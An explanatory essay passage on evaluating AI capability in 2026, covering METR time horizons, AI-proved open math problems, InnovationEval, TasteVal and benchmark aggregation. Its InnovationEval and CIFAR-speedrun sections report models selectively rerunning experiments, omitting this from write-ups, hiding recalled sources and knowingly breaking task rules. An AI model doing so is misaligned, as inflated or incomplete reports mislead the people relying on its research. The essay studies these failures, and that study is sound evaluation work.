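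This stability makes sense. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. Only errors that change with task length could distort the trend. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them unusually fast. The longest horizons would then be too short, and progress would probably be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

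In an October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. METR fits its curve assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

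Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than their baseline, a version of METR's method, on all 12 measures they tried. The largest improvements were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now several generations old. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's horizons, so METR's chart may track general skill at software tasks quite well, even where the times are misleading. Longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, so each new range of task lengths needs its own check.

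The choice of tasks introduces more error than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals often range from half to twice the reported horizon. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%.

Nearly all of Claude's drop came from the five tasks that METR's suite takes from RE-Bench, a public benchmark of AI research engineering. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, which would otherwise be an obvious explanation for the gains. METR also notes that the tasks involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 does well elsewhere. Results on altered versions of the same problems would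 be better evidence than either argument. Even if every success was genuine, five tasks shouldn't determine whether the horizon is seven hours or twelve.

### Running out of long tasks

By spring 2026, frontier models were close to the limits of METR's suite. In May, when METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The lengths of the others were estimates.

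Long tasks are expensive to build because someone has to write them, score them reliably and pay professionals to spend days on them. A METR employee predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the organisation might struggle to create enough of them to measure models through the end of 2026. Agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game. Each project would take a person working alone weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons seemed to allow.

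Those projects had unusually clear specifications. A C compiler, for instance, has a published standard to follow, and plenty of code for existing compilers is online. The achievements are good evidence that agents can keep a large, well-defined project coherent, but weaker evidence that they could do so on a project with few precedents or one whose requirements change halfway through.

METR published an expanded evaluation on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on the skills that matter for speeding up AI research, and warn that these skills are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are estimated to take humans far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.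 Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

The recent doubling time in the earlier chart was about four months, compared with about seven months in METR's original analysis of models since 2019. Many of the new human times are estimates, so they can extend the chart but add less certainty than the same number of timed tasks would. Researchers also need to check whether tasks that take humans longer are steadily harder for AI in the new range, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the old one.

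### Clean tasks and messy work

Depth depends on how well a model performs as problems become less well specified, and METR's original suite hardly tests this. METR rates its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the average task has 3.2 of these factors and none has more than eight. METR describes its tasks as automatically scored, clearly scoped and requiring little outside context, but real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

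METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance also dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic check. A program can pass every test and still be unusable because it lacks documentation, repeats code or ignores the project's conventions. A model with a long horizon may therefore stay coherent through long, well-specified work and still have little depth when the goal is vague.

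METR responds to the criticism that its tasks are too narrow by pointing to similar exponential trends in other domains. The absolute time horizons differ, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A critic writing in Transformer objects that this isn't independent confirmation, because the other benchmarks have the same faults. The critic argues that many of their human completion times are guesses, that their tasks are also unrealistic, and that AI companies train aggressively for all of these benchmarks.

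The critic is right that errors common to every benchmark could produce the same misleading trend in all of them. But skills gained by training for a benchmark are still real. If a company improves its model by training it on thousands of realistic programming projects, users with similar projects benefit. It is harder to apply the same horizon to work the model hasn't practised. When METR tried to extend its method to video understanding, the time a task took a person was a poor predictor of whether a model could do it, and Nguyen and Fithian cite another study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

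### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Data from AI companies' own work offer a check on the benchmarks. The writer Ramez Naam compared the two in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), using figures that OpenAI published about its research and figures from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. He estimated METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For matching models, the estimated 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

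Naam also estimated that the best models on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. On this evidence, OpenAI and Google can't rely on their models, which are among the best in the world, to finish a 15-minute piece of the companies' own research work 80% of the time.

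The comparison doesn't show that METR's measurements were wrong by the same factors. The 26.7-hour horizon was converted from another index and is far longer than the 70 minutes METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 in March. An error in the conversion could account for part of the gap. Naam's data also come from only two companies, and he acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of both.

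Naam also addresses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. Even a small share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its 80% horizon is nearly 4 hours. If 15% of requests are impossible as written, the 80% horizon falls to about an hour. At 19% it falls to 13 minutes, and at 20% it reaches zero. The 50% horizon would still be more than 8 hours at 19%. A 33-fold or 41-fold gap at the 80% level therefore doesn't mean that the tasks the model can handle are, in general, that much shorter than expected.

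A request should be called impossible only if no method could produce the required result. Failing such a request isn't evidence about the model's depth, but employers do need to know when a model fails because a request left out a detail that a good colleague would ask about. To separate the two cases, a company could give a sample of failed requests to its own staff, with the same files and the same chance to ask questions. It could then publish the 50% and 80% horizons, both with and without the requests that staff couldn't complete.

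Naam's finding about growth is harder to explain by a fixed error. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. A constant share of impossible requests could reduce the number of minutes the horizon gains, but it wouldn't change the percentage growth as long as the failure rate on the remaining tasks kept falling at the same pace. But if staff give models harder or vaguer work as the models improve, the measured horizon could rise slowly even while competence grows quickly. Testing each new model on the same internal tasks under the same conditions would distinguish slower progress from harder assignments.

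## Testing original work and research judgement

Original research tests what a model can do without verbatim recall of a solution, because no text contains the answer to an unsolved problem. The model may still recall most of the methods a solution requires. Research also tests abilities that few benchmarks cover, such as choosing a worthwhile question and recognising when its own results are worthless.

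### The argument that models only reuse insights

In 2025 some sceptics argued that language models can use existing insights but can't produce new ones. They pointed out that chess has at least $10^{120}$ possible games, and about $10^{40}$ remain after a player rules out the obvious blunders. Strong players manage because they inherit centuries of ideas about which moves are worth considering. Finding such ideas takes far more work than using them. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned good strategies by playing millions of games against itself, and playing a single game afterwards took perhaps 10 to 100 billion times less computing than the training.

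On this view, a language model answering a question applies what it learned in training, as AlphaGo Zero does when it plays one game. The model could in principle discover more by writing long notes to itself, but this would take an absurd amount of computing. In one version of the argument, the available computing fell short by a factor of at least a million, a gap that would take about 17 years to close if computing grew 2.25-fold each year.

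The argument is useful because results could refute it. Refuting it would require a model to solve a problem that people had tried and failed to solve, using computing that already exists. The solution would have to rest on an idea that no person had supplied and that experts couldn't find in earlier work. A proof that only combined known ideas wouldn't be enough. One success might be luck, so the result would have to be repeated on other problems.

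### Open problems that models solved in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompanied 42% of the results.

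The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard problems are for computers. In an example of the kind of problem it concerns, many unknowns each take a value from 0 to 6. Each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other, such as "$y$ is 3 more than $x$, going back to 0 after 6". If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each of the seven values for one unknown and following the rules from there. This method fails if even the best solution violates a few rules. The conjecture is that, with enough possible values, no fast method can distinguish a set of rules of which 99% can hold together from one of which at most 1% can, unless fast methods exist for thousands of other famously hard problems.

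Human researchers were still working on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone result of their own after rumours of the AI proof spread in September. But the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January he expected a full proof to take another 10 to 20 years.

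On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version of the proof followed the next day (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The result settles two other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn round. Human mathematicians did not prove the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions until 2025.

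In November, two companies proved the same conjecture on the same day. It concerns the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. For a table of numbers with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, the determinant is quick to compute with additions and multiplications, and mathematicians had believed since the 1970s that the permanent is not. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved that the number of operations for an $n \times n$ table must grow at least as fast as

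$$\exp\big(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)\big),$$

where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. OpenAI's proof gives an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, so the two proofs probably use different arguments. Two successes at separate companies are hard to put down to luck.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the whole wave by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. Not all of this was the work of models alone. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal Claude models, and it is hard to say from outside how the two divided the ideas between them.

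Counterexamples are a minority of the AI results, even though a single bad case refutes a general claim and a computer can try a great many cases. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's release, 78 of 372. The other results needed an argument that covers every case, and there are usually infinitely many cases.

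### Whether the ideas were new

Proofs about problems like unique games usually replace each possible value with a long string of bits, chosen so that reading only a few bits exposes most inconsistencies. The standard choice, the long code, turns one of ten possible values into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ bits. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years, read the AI's paper on the night of its release. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a complicated recursive construction, and that the code was neither the long code nor the known short one. She still suspected that a more natural code might also work.

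This was one expert's first reading, when hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. But she was well placed to recognise a borrowed construction, and she had little reason to overpraise the paper. She also called it so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

Moshkovitz also complained that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply "despite impossibility results". Mathematicians sometimes prove that a whole class of methods can't settle a question. For example, Gasarch explains that arguments that would still hold if computers had access to any imaginary helper can't settle whether P equals NP, because some helpers make the two equal and others make them different. A correct proof that settles such a question must contain an idea from outside the class. These theorems offer a more objective check on novelty than an expert's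 impression, although the outside idea could still come from another field.

Other results in the release vary in how much is new. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is to determine whether a single procedure can tell if each equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution in fractions. For solutions in whole numbers, mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists. That result would carry over to fractions if someone could define the whole numbers within the fractions using a suitable kind of formula, but nobody had managed to. The model's 62-page proof avoids this step. A solver limited to template recall would probably have kept looking for such a formula.

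By contrast, Leech and colleagues tentatively describe the originality of one of the most celebrated results as "nothing much". The result confines certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, to a narrower strip than any earlier result had. The paper contains a new technique but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Familiar methods can evidently still produce a surprising result, since the mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving this one without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

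In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that two solutions in the release use one of his own tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He calls both solutions "deeply creative" and thinks the two problems could hardly be further apart. The trick itself was recall, but using it also required seeing that it applied, which is the step most students missed in the tumour experiments. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the problems, so outsiders can't check every prompt for hints, but a hint that specific seems unlikely across hundreds of results.

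The sceptics' argument fails most clearly on cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, the total would be about 32 hours per solved problem, still nowhere near a million-fold shortfall. Anyone who claims that models never produce a new idea now also has to show why the unique games code isn't one. Gasarch suggests, ironically, that most mathematicians also combine known ideas and write them up badly.

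### What search and automatic checking can explain

A proof checker lets a system succeed even if most of its attempts are bad. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker can identify. Someone who sees only the final proof can't tell this system from one that succeeds on its first attempt.

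But a checker doesn't make blind search feasible. A proof with 1,000 steps and ten plausible options at each has $10^{1000}$ versions. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's release used only 1 to 20 million tokens per result. If a page takes about 1,000 tokens, that would be enough for between 17 and 330 complete drafts of a 60-page proof, with none left for other reasoning. The model must therefore have been good at choosing promising steps. The token estimate doesn't cover the zeta function result, which OpenAI obtained outside its standard procedure and probably with much more computation.

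Models also search earlier, by trial and error during reinforcement learning. *An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that this is a genuine process of variation and selection, so the knowledge it yields is substantially new. The idea comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who thought that human knowledge also grows by trial and error. If Campbell was right, the use of search doesn't count against a model. But a claim of competence should list the checker among the permitted resources, since a model that finds proofs with a checker may do much worse in a subject that has none.

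Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem. That is easy for the zeta function result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. Results without a Lean proof are more likely to contain ordinary mistakes. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for mathematics at this level.

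Understanding a proof involves more than producing it. A mathematician who understands one can say which step fails if an assumption is dropped, explain the idea briefly and use it elsewhere. There is some evidence that models can do this too. When Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra for two key properties of a component in the unique games proof, it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. Gasarch mentions that his co-blogger, Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a better written version of the proof and got one. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function result, so the model had used it elsewhere. An evaluator could also change one assumption in each theorem and ask whether the proof still holds, with experts grading the answers.

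None of this tests whether a model can choose a good problem. People had selected the 4,000 questions, and generations of mathematicians had already judged many of them important. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician who responded to Proofs and Prompts, points out that a mathematician's job also includes working out what the good conjectures should be. Much research starts without the precise goal and definite test of success that an open conjecture provides.

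### InnovationEval: inventing a method or recalling one

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that comes close to a controlled comparison of recall and invention. The AI model being tested had to devise a new way of training a language model after its initial training on text, write the code, run experiments and interpret them. The result had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a 2026 paper in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

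Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the task without having seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, then attempted the same task. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the text of the paper.

| Model | Access to the human method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
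| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | At most 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | Highest score, based on a partial copy of SDPO, but still below the original |
| Claude Fable 5 | Paper supplied | Still below the original |

To see what the 15% figure means, suppose the existing method scores 50 and SDPO scores 60. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, which would be a score of 53.5. But it made training much slower. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded the part of the improvement that came from changes the rules didn't allow. That left 15% of the gain, or a score of 51.5 in this example. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier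 methods that Sol had access to.

Both models inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average without any real improvement. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also presented their methods as more novel than they were and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

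Judged on noticing and repairing errors, this is worse than missing a mistake, because the models had enough information to cast doubt on their results and left it out of the write-ups. Anyone relying on the write-ups would have had to check every claim, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

The two Fable 5 runs give the cleanest comparison in the study because they use the same model. If the model had lacked only ideas, the paper should have let it match SDPO. It still fell short, so it also had trouble carrying out the idea. Astra's attempt suggests that recall is valuable, since Astra got the best score by reconstructing a method it very likely remembered. It searched the starting code for "SDPO", though it never mentioned SDPO as its source.

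The human side of the comparison is weaker. SDPO is a success that Epoch AI picked after publication, and many capable researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would have come up with nothing as good, so the result doesn't mean that models have 15% of a researcher's ability to innovate. A fairer baseline would come from giving several human teams the same task and budget, without the paper, and reporting how many succeeded. The study also covers only one innovation, though Epoch AI plans to repeat the method with others.

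Models can make real improvements in AI training when the target is simple. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models each had 100 million tokens to beat the human record for training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed. Fable cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds by shrinking the images, an idea that held up when checked. But it also broke the intended rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade its work to find out which gains were real.

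### Tasks that only people can grade

Automatic checks can't score most research judgement, so evaluators have to rely on experts. METR's November update included two judgement tasks related to AI research. Newsroom America reports that in one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI. METR researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

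An evaluation has to meet a high standard for METR to use it, and METR's staff probably reject many of their own ideas. The result of zero would be easier to interpret if they had also scored proposals from outside researchers without knowing who wrote them. It is still striking, because these models can complete long programming tasks.

Epoch AI's staff tested models on tasks they do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues explain that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because some requirements are much easier than others and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

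In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Critics had accused the Apple team of a similar error over the Tower of Hanoi. Astra could run the experiment, but it missed the sign that the set-up was at fault. When Fable 5.1 designed a chart from many examples of Epoch AI's style, it packed in so much information that the main point was hard to see, while a human designer made a clean and simple chart.

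In November, Hong reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it harder for them to improve by reviewing their own work. Epoch AI had dropped the task of making a basic chart from the October tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt.

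Three other tests measure whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. *TASTE* keeps only 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences. An estimated 77% of human judgements agree with the resulting labels, compared with 60% of Claude Fable 5's. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 10 points, so it was barely distinguishable from chance.

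In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025. Rather than ask for opinions, they compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The measure is biased because it counts an excellent idea that nobody else pursued as a miss, so it tests how well a model anticipates a field more than how original it is.

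*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Textbooks explain how to design a study that isolates a cause from other influences, while written advice on choosing a question is mostly vague.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments

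Jaffe and Sherburn set out to measure one part of research judgement without relying on opinions. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the problems and tests the other two skills with eight new tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences.

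The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The researcher then plans the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours on a single GPU or 120 hours have passed. Because the tested model doesn't write the code, it can't get a good score for fast programming alone.

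Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same coding model and limits, but without AI help in planning or interpreting experiments. The best attempt became the human standard for that task.

The main score is a ratio of computing time:

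$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU time the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{GPU time the model needed to reach the same score}}.$$

If the best expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it would need about 17 hours to match 40 hours of the best expert's experiments. Each attempt also cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but with an interval of 0.76 to 3.81, it may have been no faster than the best expert.

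A large multiplier can come from a small improvement in the result. Suppose an expert's score rises to 90 in the first 20 hours and then slowly to 100 by the end. A model that is only slightly better throughout might reach 100 after 20 hours and finish at 110. Its multiplier would be 2, even though its final score would be only 10% higher. In Jaffe and Sherburn's figures, the multiplier of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores relative to the experts have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

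The study took precautions against cheating. Only the coding model saw the test data, monitors checked the messages in both directions, and the researcher saw scores on a separate dataset. An automated audit followed every run, and people confirmed each violation it flagged. The audit found no violations in the official submissions of the current frontier models.

### Why TasteVal and InnovationEval can both be right

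Within a single month, two studies tested different research abilities. One found that a model was better than the best experts at directing AI research, and the other found that models couldn't produce a useful innovation.

| | TasteVal | InnovationEval |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the score on a fixed problem | Invent a training method that beats a strong existing one |
| Known methods | Count if they raise the score | Don't count as an innovation |
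| Internet | Available | Blocked |
| Code and experiments | A separate, fixed model handles them | The tested model handles them |
| GPU time | 40 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Human standard | Best expert attempt under the same limits | One published success |
| Leading model in the main test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

TasteVal's tasks are designed to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. A model that can recall thousands of published techniques can try a promising one, check the score and adjust. The tasks largely meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, which are a regular environment and prompt feedback. On InnovationEval, a model had to detect over a long project that its method had almost no effect, and it could rerun experiments until chance produced a better number. TasteVal's monitors would have made it much harder to do this without detection.

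The results also differ partly because the human standards differ. Experts given 40 GPU-hours for an unfamiliar problem will often do worse than they would over several months in their own laboratory, while SDPO represents researchers at their most successful. An average model could look impressive compared with those experts but weak compared with SDPO.

Newer models might simply be better. Opus 5.5 was not in InnovationEval's main test, so its score there could have been much higher than Sol's. To find out which difference matters, an evaluator could give one model both tasks and then change the conditions one at a time, for example by adding TasteVal's coding model and monitors to InnovationEval. If the score rose sharply, the main weakness would be in running experiments and reporting them honestly. If the score hardly changed, the main weakness would more likely be a shortage of new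 ideas.

The 2026 proofs partly fit the same pattern. Mathematics supplies a fixed goal, and Lean can check a proof with almost no risk of accepting a false one. But the unique games code was an invention, so models can produce new ideas in at least some fields. They may have a harder time in machine learning because a bad idea can look good there by chance, whereas a false step in a formal proof fails the check.

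### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

The difficulty Mitchell raised about mathematics applies to all of these tests. If a model's training data includes nearly everything written, nobody can say how far a new problem lies from that data. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, that would remove most of the doubt. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

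The date is well chosen because most of the necessary ideas were already in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and two years later he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over small regions. Mathematicians had studied curved spaces since the 1850s, but nobody had yet described gravity as the curvature of space and time. A model that only recalled templates would more likely produce a repaired version of Newton's theory, which is what several physicists tried in the next few years.

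Physics also provides a way to score the answer. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, so a model could adjust a wrong theory to fit that number. The bending of starlight is a better test. For light that just grazes the Sun, general relativity gives an angle of

$$\delta = \frac{4GM}{c^2R} \approx 1.75 \text{ arcseconds},$$

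where $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. Einstein's own calculation in 1911 gave only half of this, and astronomers didn't measure it until 1919. A model that derived 1.75 could not have taken the value from any text of the period.

The main difficulty would be keeping later knowledge out of the training data. Scanned books often have modern introductions, catalogues contain wrong dates, and a single footnote about curved space could spoil the experiment. Far less text survives from before 1912 than frontier models normally train on, so the model might fail because it had too little data. Developers would also have to leave modern physics problems out of reinforcement learning.

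The prompt matters as much as the data. Asking for a theory in which matter curves space gives away the central idea. Even asking the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity tells it which problem to work on, and choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement. Testers could start with no direction, add one hint at a time and record how many the model needs. They could also give the same model other puzzles that were solved soon after the cutoff, such as the matching coastlines that Alfred Wegener explained by continental drift in 1912 and the spectrum of hydrogen that Niels Bohr explained in 1913.

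## Telling deeper capability from wider capability over successive models

A new model can score higher than its predecessor because its capability is wider or because it is deeper. When capability widens, the model improves mainly in domains its developer has newly trained it on. Its variant gaps in older domains stay the same, and it does no better with unfamiliar rules. When capability deepens, the variant gaps shrink, skills carry over to settings further from the training, and the model gets better at long tasks in fields it hasn't practised.

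The invented figures below are percentages of correct answers. The old model has practised maths but not accounting. In the widening case, its successor has practised both. In the deepening case, the successor still hasn't practised accounting, but it has learned more general methods.

| Test | Old model | New model, widening | New model, deepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, original problems | 90 | 90 | 92 |
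| Maths, altered problems | 60 | 60 | 82 |
| Accounting, original problems | 42 | 88 | 50 |
| Accounting, altered problems | 28 | 60 | 44 |
| Games with invented rules | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| Long tasks in an unfamiliar field | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| **Average** | **42** | **55** | **55** |

The average rises by 13 points either way. Under widening, accounting has a variant gap of 28 points, close to the 30-point gap in maths. Under deepening, the variant gap in maths shrinks from 30 points to 10, and the score on games with invented rules nearly doubles. The score on original maths problems hardly changes, so anyone who looked only at that row would mistake the new model for a minor update.

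### How a ceiling can imitate deepening

A shrinking gap between scores on original and altered problems is weaker evidence of deeper capability when scores approach 100%. Suppose three successive models get better at maths, but altering a problem divides each model's odds of answering correctly by six. The gap will shrink as their scores approach 100%, even though familiarity matters just as much to each model.

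| Model | Original problems (%) | Altered problems (%) | Variant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 33 | 42 |
| Second | 95 | 76 | 19 |
| Third | 99 | 94 | 5 |

The third model is more useful on these altered problems, but its gap is small only because the problems are easy for it. On a harder set where it gets 75% of the originals right, the 42-point gap would return. Evaluators should therefore use problems hard enough that both the old and new models make many mistakes, and compare the gaps in log-odds as well as in percentage points.

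Scores on real benchmarks also reach a ceiling. Four of the late-2026 models tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but scored from 50% to 81% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard settings.

### Combining many benchmarks into one number

Old benchmarks become too easy and new ones start out too hard, so models released years apart seldom have informative scores on the same tests. Educational testers face this problem when students sit different exams. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The probability of a right answer is

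$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the solver's capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and the slope $a$ sets how sharply the chance of success rises as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A solver whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

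The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this formula with a whole benchmark in place of a question and the expected score in place of $P$. The current version covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

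Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that pace, a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI can separate successive frontier models for only about a year.

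The formula also implies that nearly perfect scores barely differ between models of different capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 98.5%, and one 30 points above it should score 99.8%. That 10-point gap represents more than eight months of progress but would change the score by only about one percentage point. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

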